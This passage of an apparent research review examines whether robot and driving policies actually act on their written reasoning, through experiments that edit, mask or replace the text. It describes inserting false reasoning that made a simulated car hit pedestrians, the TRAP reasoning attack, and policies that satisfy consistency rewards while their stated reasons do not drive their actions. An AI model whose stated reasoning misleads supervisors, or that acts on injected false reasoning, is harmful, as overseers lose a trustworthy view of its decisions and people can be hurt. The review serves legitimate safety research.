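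Other policies rely more heavily on their text. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy less than a third the size of DeepThinkVLA. At the start of an attempt, the policy writes a plan that breaks the instruction into ordered subgoals. Before each chunk of eight movements, it then writes three short items: its current step in the plan, the state of the gripper, and the next action.

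Lee and colleagues edited this text in 20 attempts on LIBERO-Spatial and 20 on LIBERO-Goal. They chose attempts that the policy had also made without the edits, succeeding in all 40.

| Edit | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Empty plan | 80% | 40% |
| Plan for a different task | 75% | 35% |
| All reasoning text removed | 0% | 0% |

Forty attempts is a small sample, but the effect of emptying the plan is too large to be chance. Sixteen attempts changed from success to failure, and none could change the other way because there were no failures to begin with. If the edit made no systematic difference, a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 100,000. The total failure without any text is harder to interpret, because removing the text also changed the position in the network that the action generator reads from. The policy might therefore have failed regardless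 of the text's content.

The plan mattered more on LIBERO-Goal than on LIBERO-Spatial, as it did in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the plan influences the actions. However, an empty plan did almost as much harm as a false one, with only two fewer failures in 40 attempts. An empty plan doesn't direct the arm to a wrong goal, so much of the harm could come from the lack of a correct plan or from an input that wasn't in the training data. The scores cover only the task in the instruction, so we can't tell from them whether the robot attempted the other task when it was given that task's plan.

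The plan may also affect the arm indirectly, through the text that the policy writes before each movement. On LIBERO-Spatial, this text normally moved back to an earlier step of the plan in 0.8% of chunks, compared with 13.0% when the plan was empty. Emptying the plan therefore disrupted the text, which could in turn have changed the arm's movements. Editing the three short items while leaving the plan intact would show how much they matter on their own.

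Retraining gave very different results. When Lee and colleagues trained a version that never wrote a plan, its success rate on the LIBERO-Plus version of the Spatial suite was only 1.3 points lower, 86.3% instead of 87.6%. A version trained with no reasoning text at all lost 3.4 points. A network can therefore learn these tasks almost as well without a plan, but one that learned with a plan may fail when the plan is removed. So a large drop after an edit doesn't show that reasoning had made the policy much better.

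Policies vary widely in how much they rely on their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite TRAP, a study of attacks on robot reasoning, which paired each policy's reasoning with an instruction for a different task. GraspVLA completed the task described in its reasoning in 94.20% of trials and never completed the instructed task. DeepThinkVLA is much less one-sided, at least on LIBERO-Goal, where both its instruction and its reasoning affect which goal it achieves.

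The experiments on DeepThinkVLA and CoTinyVLA took place in simulation, where researchers can repeat an attempt exactly. A physical arm never starts twice from the same position, so small effects of the text are harder to separate from chance. In Zawalski and colleagues' test on the WidowX arm, the operator also chose when to step in and what to say. A later test could isolate the effect of the words by having the operator interrupt at the same point in every attempt and sometimes give a false correction. If the robot acts on what its text means, it should reach for the wrong object when the correction names it.

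## What happens when a driving policy's reasoning is rewritten?

Rewriting a driving policy's reasoning can make the car brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist or drive into a pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber compared three policies using their VLADriveBench framework. When the reasoning was rewritten, one policy changed the car's speed for reasons unrelated to what the words meant, even though its speed agreed with its text better than the other two policies' did.

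The three policies were ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5. All three drove in the CARLA simulator, first with their own reasoning text and then with text the researchers inserted.

### Poor descriptions, good agreement

Nguyen and colleagues built 18 scenarios with clear weather, no other traffic and a single thing to respond to: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Every policy drove each scenario three times. Three language models then labelled the policies' written reasoning by majority vote, recording the intended action, whether the text mentioned the important object, the colour of any traffic light, and any invented details. A person who independently labelled 200 of the texts almost always gave the same labels.

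ORION's texts were the least accurate. When a pedestrian was in its lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, they mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the Alpamayo models. Within 10 metres of a red light, those of its texts that mentioned the light gave the right colour only 54% of the time. With a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of its texts described something that wasn't there, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. The researchers read 126 of ORION's texts, and 14.3% contradicted themselves. For Alpamayo the rate was below 0.2%.

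For the agreement score described earlier, an ambiguous intention or target speed could count as two things at once, such as holding speed and slowing down, and any overlap counted as agreement. The researchers gave each metre of road equal weight, so that a long wait at a red light wouldn't dominate the average. At 10 to 20 metres from the object, the agreement rates were:

| Scenario | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
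|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82% | 100% | 99% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100% | 50% | 82% |
| Red light | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Green light | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Stop sign | 74% | 92% | 100% |

ORION averages 87% over these seven rows, compared with 76% for Alpamayo R1 and 67% for Alpamayo 1.5. ORION doesn't score highest in every row, but its score never falls far, while each Alpamayo model has rows in which about half the road or more counts as a mismatch.

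### How a lag lowers the score

Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 13% for a stopped car, even though its text mentioned the car every time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute low scores like this to a lag. The vehicle brakes early and is already crawling well before it reaches the obstacle, but its text still says to slow down. Suppose the vehicle has slowed to 2 metres per second with 20 metres to go, and then creeps forward. Its text still reads "stop for the car", while its target speed stays at 2 metres per second. Every metre of the approach then counts as a mismatch, even though the vehicle began slowing for the car several seconds earlier.

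The lag can lower the score only when the car is moving slowly but faster than 1 metre per second, because below that speed the scoring rule counts a steady speed as compatible with slowing down. The Alpamayo models often drove at low speeds above this threshold. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, their target speed was within 10% of their current speed in all but one of 4,542 cases, regardless of the text. Their agreement with the text at those speeds therefore depended on very small changes in target speed. ORION's target speed changed more, and it was compatible with 96.5% of the texts that called for acceleration and 85.7% of those that called for slowing.

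A similar timing mismatch may have lowered DeepThinkVLA's gripper score, though its text seemed to come before the movement rather than after it.

### ORION speeds up when the text says to stop

To find out what ORION's text causes, Nguyen and colleagues put it on an empty city street with the traffic light fixed at green and replaced its text at every step. They had already checked that reinserting its own text made practically no difference. These are its average speeds over three drives with each text:

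| Inserted text | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 6.45 |
| Slow down and stop for a pedestrian | 8.17 |
| Slow down and stop for an animal | 8.15 |
| Slow down and stop for a red light | 8.18 |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | 6.35 |
| Text ORION once wrote before braking | 5.43 |
| The same text with its words shuffled | 5.41 |
| "depicts", 3 times in each answer | 8.18 |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | 3.53 |

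With the three texts that called for a stop, the car drove close to the simulator's limit of 8.5 metres per second. It braked in about one step per drive, compared with 20 when it used its own text. With the text that called for acceleration, it drove slightly slower than usual.

Inserting the text that ORION once wrote before braking slows the car, even though the decision stated in the text is to maintain speed and follow the lane. The scene it describes is an urban street in good weather with one car far ahead. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the list of objects or the driving decision, the effect often stayed the same. Changing the scene description did alter the effect, although that part is mostly about the buildings, the weather and the road surface. A supervisor reading the text would look first at the decision, which is among the parts that least affect how the car drives.

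Unfamiliar images can't explain the result, because ORION was trained on data from the CARLA simulator. Manalu and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of real streets. When they reversed the decision in ORION's text, the predicted path moved no more than it did after a paraphrase. Deleting the text moved the path 0.18 metres further than a paraphrase did, averaged over its waypoints. So ORION needs some text to drive as it normally does, but it doesn't appear to act on the text's meaning.

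### Alpamayo-1.5 brakes for an invented car

Alpamayo writes its reasoning as a single sentence, so Nguyen and colleagues inserted sentences in the same style, such as "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane," while the car was on an empty road. The table shows how much each sentence changed the distance the car planned to travel in the next two seconds, and how far ahead or behind the car was after driving for 5.9 seconds with the sentence inserted at every step.

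| Inserted sentence | Planned distance, city street | Planned distance, suburban road | Distance driven after 5.9 s, city street (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to +1.1) |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

All the planned distances changed in the direction the sentence called for, so the meaning of the text affected the plans. The changes look small because each comes from a single edit to the reasoning, made when the car was already moving at its normal speed. In the closed-loop drives, each new plan started from the lower speed that the previous one had produced. The sentence about a stationary car put the policy's car 2.1 metres behind after two seconds of driving and 10.2 metres behind after four.

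The sentence about accelerating had a much weaker effect. It lengthened the planned path, but any gain over a whole drive on the city street was too small to detect. The car may have had little room to go faster on an empty road.

The suburban road was a better demonstration. Without intervention, Alpamayo-1.5 failed to finish that route in all four attempts. It wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and got stuck. With the sentence about a clear road inserted, it finished every time. The inserted sentence was true and the policy's own text was false, so this is a case of actionability, in which correcting the text corrected the driving. It also suggests that the false text had caused the car to get stuck, though an order to accelerate might have freed a car stuck for some other reason.

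### A real pedestrian and a "clear" road

On an empty road, the cameras show nothing that contradicts the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore placed simulated obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 and kept inserting the claim that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. When the model's own reasoning was left unchanged, the car always stopped for these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Outcome with the false sentence |
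|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 drives |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 drives |
| Stopped car filling the lane | no effect, the car still stopped |

A false sentence in the reasoning made the car run over a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for, so the text can determine even a high-stakes decision. But when another car filled the lane, the images completely overrode the text. The observation therefore still affects the decision *d* after the text is written, and how much depends on the scene.

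Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a threshold of visual salience, meaning that the policy follows the text when an obstacle is hard to see but not when the obstacle dominates the image. The drives are few, but the contrast between pedestrians and the car is probably not due to chance. If the type of obstacle made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1 time in 100.

The threshold is more speculative. Moving the pedestrian to the middle of the lane should have made them easier to see, but one fewer collision in four drives is not evidence of a trend. A stopped car also differs from a pedestrian in more than visibility. Alpamayo learned from recordings of real traffic, where cars often wait behind other cars and people rarely stand in the lane, so it may have learned to associate stopped cars more strongly with braking. Testing pedestrians and cars at several distances would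 help separate the effect of visibility from the effect of training.

### Would it happen on real roads?

Both Alpamayo models learned from NVIDIA's own recordings of real roads, but licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing them on such data. CARLA's images look different, so the models probably got less information from their cameras and relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of their effects as upper limits. They expect the directions of the effects to hold up because the architecture's path generator uses both the images and the text. But the architecture alone doesn't justify that expectation, because training determines how the text affects the path, as ORION's response to "slow down and stop" illustrates.

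Manalu and colleagues provide a better check, because they edited Alpamayo's text on 349 recorded events from real roads, in the format the models trained on. They had a language model rewrite the stated decision, negated it with a template, or replaced it with a decision from another scene. Averaged over the waypoints, these edits moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.48 to 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, and they moved its end point 1.6 to 2.1 metres more. Blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres. So the meaning of the text affects the path on real roads too, but the effect is only 14% to 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras.

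Manalu and colleagues measured a distance without a direction, so their results can't show whether the car turned or braked in line with the new text. The two experiments partly complement each other, since Nguyen and colleagues measured direction on unfamiliar images and Manalu and colleagues measured sensitivity to meaning on familiar ones. Nobody has yet reported direction and sensitivity to meaning in the same test.

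Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text moved its path only 5 millimetres more than paraphrasing it did. Perhaps, like DeepThinkVLA, the policy can do without its own text in most scenes but can still act wrongly when that text is false.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the scenes, using image-editing software to remove the object that the policy had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The policy then wrote a new text, which never treated the missing object as still present, so the stated reasons did respond to the images. The path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

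As reported earlier, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in fewer than half of the scenes. The typical end points for "left" and "right" were a centimetre apart, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on its own data. This may be weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems, because the Alpamayo sentences that Manalu and colleagues quote are about nudging past obstacles, which might shift a car by half a metre within its lane. If the road bends the other way, the path will end on the "wrong" side even though the car made the nudge. Comparing each end point with the centre of the lane would be fairer.

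In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text in a real street scene with explanations that called for incompatible manoeuvres. The predicted path didn't change at all, whichever of the model's inputs they hid. They present this as proof that such cases exist, and a single scene can't prove more than that. The result fits the idea that the text's influence varies greatly from one scene to the next.

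### Why is version 1.5 more responsive than R1?

The same sentences had much weaker effects on Alpamayo-R1. Its planned distance over two seconds rose by 0.05 metres with the acceleration sentence and fell by 0.04 with the pedestrian sentence and 0.07 with the car sentence. Nguyen and colleagues describe these effects as three to five times weaker than those on version 1.5, but compared with the city-street figures, they are 1.6 to 8 times weaker, depending on the sentence. R1 also drove too erratically on these roads for a clean closed-loop comparison. Manalu and colleagues also found weaker effects on R1 using real recordings. When a language model rewrote the decision, R1's path moved about three-quarters as far as version 1.5's, but with the other two edits it moved less than a fifth as far.

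Nguyen and colleagues credit the text's greater influence to reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used in version 1.5 partly to align the text with the driving. But they also say that version 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, and any of these changes could have made the text more influential. A better language model, for example, might represent "stop" and "accelerate" more distinctly, which would make it easier for the path generator to respond differently to each. Manalu and colleagues say the two versions differ only in their training after the initial stage, so their accounts also conflict on what changed. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing two copies of one model that were identical until that stage.

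### When the text always says "turn right"

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning from a driving policy's training changed its planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route caused large drops. It proposed that reasoning is a by-product of training with no causal role in planning. But as with CoTinyVLA, comparing separately trained policies can't show whether the original policy uses its reasoning text. Testing that requires editing the text and checking whether the policy's plan changes.

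*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto in which rewriting a policy's reasoning had one of the largest effects in this literature. In one task, the policy navigates underground car parks. It receives a camera image and a goal, such as finding the exit or the lift. It writes a description of the signs and arrows, an analysis and a decision, then gives a command such as "turn right". The researchers replaced the written reasoning in every test case with the same passage, which describes a right-turn exit sign and ends with "Navigation decision: turn right."

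When the policy's reasoning was rewritten, its F1 score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. F1 combines the share of the policy's commands that are correct with the share of the correct commands that it gives. The images and instructions were unchanged, so the rewritten text must have caused the fall. A policy that followed the text completely would always answer "turn right" and score only where a right turn was correct.

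The policy might have been copying the words "turn right" without using the reasoning before them. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues let the policy write its own text and then swapped words such as "left" and "right" in it. The F1 score fell to 16.80%, which they take as evidence that the policy follows the conclusion of its reasoning and isn't merely matching words. But this doesn't rule out copying, because the edit also swapped the direction in the final decision, and a policy that copied the last direction it had written would fail in the same way. In their example, the text still mentions a left-turn sign for the lift but now concludes that the car should turn right. A better test would change the signs in the text and leave out the decision, so that the policy had to work out the turn itself.

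Either way, the stated decision largely determines the command. But the command is itself a few words of text, and "turn right" nearly repeats "the decision is to turn right". The other task, which is closer to actual driving, requires the policy to produce five waypoints towards a target, such as a parked silver SUV. Lin and colleagues inserted a passage that always called for steering to the front right, and the average displacement error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. When they instead swapped left and right in the policy's own text, the error was 1.88 metres, although many of those texts contained no direction to swap.

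A path can move a lot even when its error rises only slightly. For example, if a path is two metres too far left, moving it four metres to the right leaves the error unchanged. Still, the contrast with the navigation task is large, and it resembles the contrast in robot arms between choosing an object and the details of the movement.

### Measuring what the image and the text contribute

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the image and the text each help the policy reach the correct decision. Write *v* for the image, *q* for the instruction, *z* for the text and *d* for the correct decision. The two measures are

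c_v = log π(d | v, q) − log π(d | ṽ, q)

c_r = log π(d | v, q, z) − log π(d | v, q, z̃)

Here ṽ is a black image, and z̃ is meaningless padding of the same length as the original text. Each measure compares the probability of the correct decision with and without one kind of content, and the researchers average it over the test set. Zero means removing the content makes no difference, and a negative value means the content makes the correct decision less likely.

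For navigation, c_v (the image) was 0.25 and c_r (the text) was 1.81. If the logarithms are natural, the text typically made the correct command about six times as likely (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1), and the image made it about 1.3 times as likely. For the waypoints, the image had the larger value, 0.48 compared with 0.09 for the text.

The policy writes its text from the image, so the image also affects the decision through the text. If the text stays in place when the image goes black, c_v measures only the image's direct effect, and a low value doesn't mean that the decision depends little on what the cameras show. The second measure tracks the correct decision, so it records how much the text helps rather than how much influence it has. If a text made the correct decision six times as likely in half the cases and one-sixth as likely in the other half, it would have great influence, but the measure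 would average zero.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues then trained a policy to give its decision before its reasoning. They call this order "decide-then-explain", and the usual one "think-then-act". The usual order follows the equation given earlier for text and movement, in which the probability of the movement depends on the text. In the notation above, the reversed order is

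π(d, z | v, q) = π(d | v, q) · π(z | d, v, q)

In the reversed version, the text no longer appears in the factor for the decision. The network generates its output from left to right, so the command is complete before the first word of the explanation exists. Editing the explanation cannot change the command, and c_r is zero by design. (Lin and colleagues say that such a value should count as "not applicable", although their tables give it as 0.00.)

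The reversed order did slightly better than the usual one, and slightly better than a policy trained without any reasoning:

| Training and use | Navigation F1 | Average waypoint error |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | 73.49% | 1.82 m |
| Reasoning first | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Decision first | 74.50% | 1.80 m |
| Reasoning first, with better-written training texts | 73.85% | 1.74 m |

The text in the third row is strictly an after-the-fact explanation. It can be plausible, and it can agree with the command because the policy writes it with the command in view. Learning to write it also seems to have improved the decisions. Lin and colleagues attribute that improvement to training, where the explanations shape the same network weights that produce the command. The reasoning is therefore functional, but it cannot be faithful in the causal sense, because the policy has already produced the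 command. This is less certain for the waypoints, because the paper's list of output formats places them after the explanation. If the policy generates them in that order, the explanation could still affect them.

Generating the command before the navigation text also saves time. The text averages 130 tokens and the command has three, so a car that stops there gets the command about 44 times sooner. It then has no explanation to show unless it generates one later.

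The two policies differ in how they were trained as well as in the order they use when driving, so the better score can't be credited to the order alone. Lin and colleagues call the reversal a "structural probe" and say it doesn't identify where the decision comes from. They announce a further test, in which a policy trained to reason first must decide first, but report no result.

Another of their experiments comes close to filling the gap. They trained a single policy on an equal mixture of reasoning-first and decision-first examples, then tested it in each order. The F1 score was 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first. Since the weights were identical, training can't explain the difference. Training on the mixture also reduced the text's contribution when the text came first, from 1.81 to 0.31. A policy that has also been trained to decide without its text seems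 to rely on the text less, even when it is available.

The advantage of deciding first also depends on the quality of the text and the policy's general ability. The policy in the last row of the table reasoned first but had learned from shorter texts, limited to the signs and objects that bear on the decision. It beat the decision-first policy on waypoints but lost to it on navigation. Reasoning first raised the F1 score from 63.73% to 68.89% for a version with no driving training before these tasks, but lowered it by about 1.3 points for the two stronger versions. Lin and colleagues add that their tasks are short, so the results may not extend to long plans, and that their driving data is private, so the exact figures are hard to reproduce.

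Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a robot arm, using OpenVLA on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. The arm succeeded in 67.1% of attempts when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it acted first. A version without reasoning had scored 62.0%, but that figure comes from other researchers' work. The 2.1-point advantage for acting first could be chance, because with ten attempts at each task, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points if the attempts are independent. They also left out attempts in which the arm never moved, which could favour either version. They didn't edit the arm's text, so the experiment can't show whether the arm followed its reasoning when it reasoned first.

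## Can a policy be made to act on what it says?

Several methods make a robot's movements match its stated plan more often, but there is little evidence that they make the plan cause the movements. The best case for a causal effect comes from a method that leaves the policy unchanged and uses a separate program to compare possible movements with the plan before the robot acts. The plan then affects what the robot does even if the policy makes little use of it. Other methods reward the policy during training, choose the texts it learns from, or limit what its action generator receives.

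### Generate ten movements, carry out one

Wu and colleagues found that when their policy generated a movement that missed its plan, it could often generate a better one for the same plan. Their method, SEAL, takes advantage of this without any further training:

1. The policy writes its next subgoal, such as picking up the soup, and generates ten candidate movements. Each candidate runs until the policy would next write text.
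2. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the candidates, one each.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the subgoal, an image from the start of the task and images of the candidate's result. It judges whether the candidate achieved the subgoal.
4. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

With a policy trained on the largest of three datasets, SEAL raised success in every kind of test:

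| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Irrelevant objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera viewpoint | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

SEAL can only choose among movements that the policy generates. It raised success from 30% to 82% on one of the new combinations, putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket. When the robot had to fetch the milk and the tomato sauce instead, success rose only from 2% to 4%, presumably because hardly any of the candidate movements worked.

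The gains also depend on near-perfect predictions. Wu and colleagues predicted each candidate's result with copies of the same simulator in which they tested the robot. Once a candidate passed, they set every copy to the state that candidate had reached. In effect, the robot could try each subgoal ten times and keep a successful attempt. A physical robot can't undo a failed attempt, so it would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them to predict results. Wu and colleagues suggest these options but did not test them.

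Speed is another obstacle. Average computing time per step rose from 147 to 347 milliseconds when the number of candidates rose from one to ten. But each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, so these averages must spread the wait over the many steps of a subgoal. A physical robot would probably stand still for several seconds before each subgoal. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially about whether the gripper was touching an object and about objects hidden behind others.

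SEAL scores movements by whether their outcome matches the plan, so it might seem to produce only agreement. But the checker reads the plan, which gives the text a new route to the robot's behaviour. Consider policy A from the earlier example, which mostly reaches for whichever object is nearer. When the cup is nearer and the plan names the bowl, it reaches for the bowl only 20% of the time. If it generates ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one goes for the bowl is

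1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If the checker never erred, changing the plan from "cup" to "bowl" would therefore lower the probability of reaching for the cup by about 89 percentage points, compared with 15 for policy A alone. The robot as a whole would then act on its plan, even though the network is unchanged.

Real candidates aren't independent, as the failures with the milk suggest. Wu and colleagues also didn't edit any plans to measure the effect. The tighter link would make wrong plans more harmful, because the checker would reject a movement that followed the instruction but not the plan. This rarely mattered on their familiar tasks, where the plans were always correct.

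### Rewarding success

Yin and colleagues tried to create the link between reasoning and action during training. They argue that written reasoning helps a robot only under two conditions, one of which is that the network generates text token by token but movements in parallel. When they trained π0-FAST, their starting policy, to generate both token by token, its average success on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%. DeepThinkVLA, which generates movements in parallel, reached 96.8% after supervised training.

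The other condition bears directly on faithfulness. Yin and colleagues argue that training must tie the text to success at the task, because supervised fine-tuning alone teaches the network to imitate the style of the annotations. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt earns a reward if it succeeds and a small extra reward if its text has the right format. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with its group:

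advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight attempts succeed and all eight have the right format. If success is worth 1, each success has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure one of about −1.73. Training uses this one number to make every token in an attempt more or less likely, whether the token is part of a word or a movement. It therefore reinforces the text of a successful attempt even if that text is false, such as a claim that the gripper is holding a pot it has not yet reached. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to its supervised version, but the reward does not depend on what the text means.

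To test the link, Yin and colleagues changed the simulated arm's joint limits, so that it had to reach the same subgoals by different movements. They ran the policy with its own text and with the text masked by placeholders:

| Version of DeepThinkVLA | Success with its own text | Success with masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 68.8% |

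The supervised version scored 32.0 points lower than it did under ordinary conditions. π0-FAST, which writes no reasoning, dropped by about as much, 31.6 points. After reinforcement learning the drop was 24.4 points, or 27.7 points when the text was masked. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the policy to use the text in its planning.

The results for the supervised version with masked text cast doubt on this conclusion. If reinforcement learning had strengthened the link between the text and the movements, masking the text should have lowered success more after training than before. It lowered success by 4.3 points before and 3.8 points after. Reinforcement learning raised success by 7.8 points with the text in place and 8.3 points with it masked, so it seems to have improved the movements without making them depend more on the text.

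The reasoning did improve performance, however. Yin and colleagues trained versions of the same network that never wrote text, and in ordinary conditions these scored 4.1 points lower before reinforcement learning and 3.2 points lower after it. Here too, most of the benefit was present before the reinforcement learning that was supposed to create it.

The text can also disrupt the arm. When Yin and colleagues replaced the text with random content, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 96.8% to 60.2%, though masking it made little difference. They suggest that the policy uses the text when it is coherent and otherwise relies on the images. They may be right, but random content doesn't specify any particular movement, so the drop doesn't show that the arm follows the text's meaning.

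Karnik and colleagues tested for that more directly, and none of their edits detectably changed how far the gripper advanced towards its target. They conclude that DeepThinkVLA's actionability is still limited, despite training meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and action.

Nobody knows yet whether such reinforcement learning would do better on a physical arm. Yin and colleagues trained theirs with supervised learning only, because reinforcement learning would have required many failed grasps and collisions.

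### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* describes using reinforcement learning to reward a policy for better paths, better reasoning as graded by a large reasoning model, and consistency between its reasoning and its actions. Reasoning quality improved by 45% and consistency by 37%.

A policy that writes "yield" and then drives on can become more consistent by learning to brake after writing "yield", to write "keep speed" instead, or to write something vague enough to fit either path. Only the first changes the driving, and even then the car may be braking because of what the cameras show rather than what it wrote. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to edited text than R1 does, but the two versions may differ in too many ways to attribute this to the reward.

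Foutter and colleagues wanted a reward that covers the whole text, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the justification fits the description. They trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, to judge the five pairs in their consistency check. They trained it on data from 40,000 driving records, half of them deliberately corrupted to contain contradictions. Google's Gemini labelled each pair in these records as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 records, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

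For each pair (u, v), Pinocchio estimates the probability c(u, v) that the two items fit together. Apart from a term for following the required format, the reward for the driving policy is

reward = −ADE + Σ log c(u, v)

where ADE is the average displacement error and the sum runs over the five pairs. The logarithm makes a single contradiction expensive. A pair with a probability of 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.1, and a pair with a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3.

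Foutter and colleagues trained the policy on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared it with two other policies, one rewarded for the accuracy of its path and one rewarded when a vision-language model judged its reasoning consistent with expert reasoning.

| Reward | Displacement error | All five pairs fit | Command fits path | Justification fits path |
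|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Likeness to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent policy, and its displacement error was only about 4% higher than that of the policy trained for path accuracy. But it beat the policy trained to match expert reasoning by only 3.9 points on consistency in Germany and 2.4 points on new American scenes. The expert-reasoning policy also described the scene correctly more often, in 76.9% of cases compared with 69.2% for Pinocchio's policy. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored all these results, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases as a judge.

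In the policy trained only for path accuracy, the share of fully consistent outputs rose from 27.7% to 43.4%, even though the reward ignored the content of the text. This is probably because the policy had learned its text from explanations of human driving, so its paths fitted those explanations better as they became more like a human driver's. Agreement can therefore rise substantially without any change in how much the text influences the path.

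### Sixty-six invented hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they also ran the four policies below on the 66 edited hazard scenes described earlier. Converted from percentages to scenes, Gemini's judgements were:

| Policy | Text responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
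| Likeness to expert reasoning | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Path accuracy | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

(The percentages for Alpamayo-1.5 imply 65 scenes instead of 66.)

Even the best policy responded correctly in both its words and its path only 7.6% of the time. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo-1.5's rate, but the difference is two scenes and could easily be due to chance.

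The Pinocchio policy's path handled the hazard in 21 scenes. In 16 of those, its text either missed the hazard or didn't match the path. If a car steers round a fire that its text never mentions, it must be using the cameras directly, unless the path was suitable by luck. If the text and the path had responded to hazards independently, both would have responded in about 12 × 21 / 66 ≈ 4 scenes, close to the five that Gemini counted. Training for consistency had clearly not stopped the policy from using the cameras directly to choose its path.

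### Can a policy earn the reward without using its text?

The main objection to rewarding consistency is that a policy can pass all five checks, and so fully satisfy Pinocchio, while computing its path directly from the images. Its text would then have no effect on where the car goes.

More of the same training wouldn't necessarily help. Policies A and B behave identically in ordinary running, so they would earn the same reward for agreement between their plans and actions, and the reward wouldn't push policy A towards policy B. Rewarding the robot for carrying out edited plans would favour policy B, which follows them far more often.

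Such a reward is harder to compute for driving. A recording contains only the path the human driver took, so if an experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the recording has no right turn to compare with the policy's path. A simulator can score the new manoeuvre, but the edit has to be feasible and safe enough to be worth teaching.

Foutter and colleagues trained one comparison policy with a reward that used swapped reasoning texts from earlier outputs. Its outputs were fully consistent in 43.9% of cases, about the same as for a policy rewarded only for path accuracy. This doesn't mean the swaps failed, because consistency in ordinary running can't show whether the text has gained influence over the policy's actions. The researchers don't report what happens when someone edits the trained policy's text.

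An easier solution might be to concentrate the reward for agreement between plan and action on scenes with more than one good option. Suppose the cup and the bowl are equally near, either will do, and the policy picks one at random as it writes its plan. The image doesn't reveal which one it picked, so an action generator that ignored the text would match the plan only about half the time, and the reward would favour a policy that used the text. On an empty straight road, the same reward would achieve little, because the image is enough to predict both the written plan and the path.

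Whatever the reward, the most convincing evidence would come from editing the same policy's text before and after training and checking whether its movements follow the edited text more often after training. Yin and colleagues' masking experiment has the right before-and-after design, but masked text doesn't specify a different movement for the policy to follow.

### Learning from texts that predict the movement

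A network should be more likely to use its text if the text helps it predict the movement. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose training texts on this basis in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*. For robot arms, they start with seven kinds of text for each demonstration: the plan, the visible objects, the current subtask, the next move, the gripper's position, and explanations of the subtask and the move. They leave out some kinds at random to produce many combinations.

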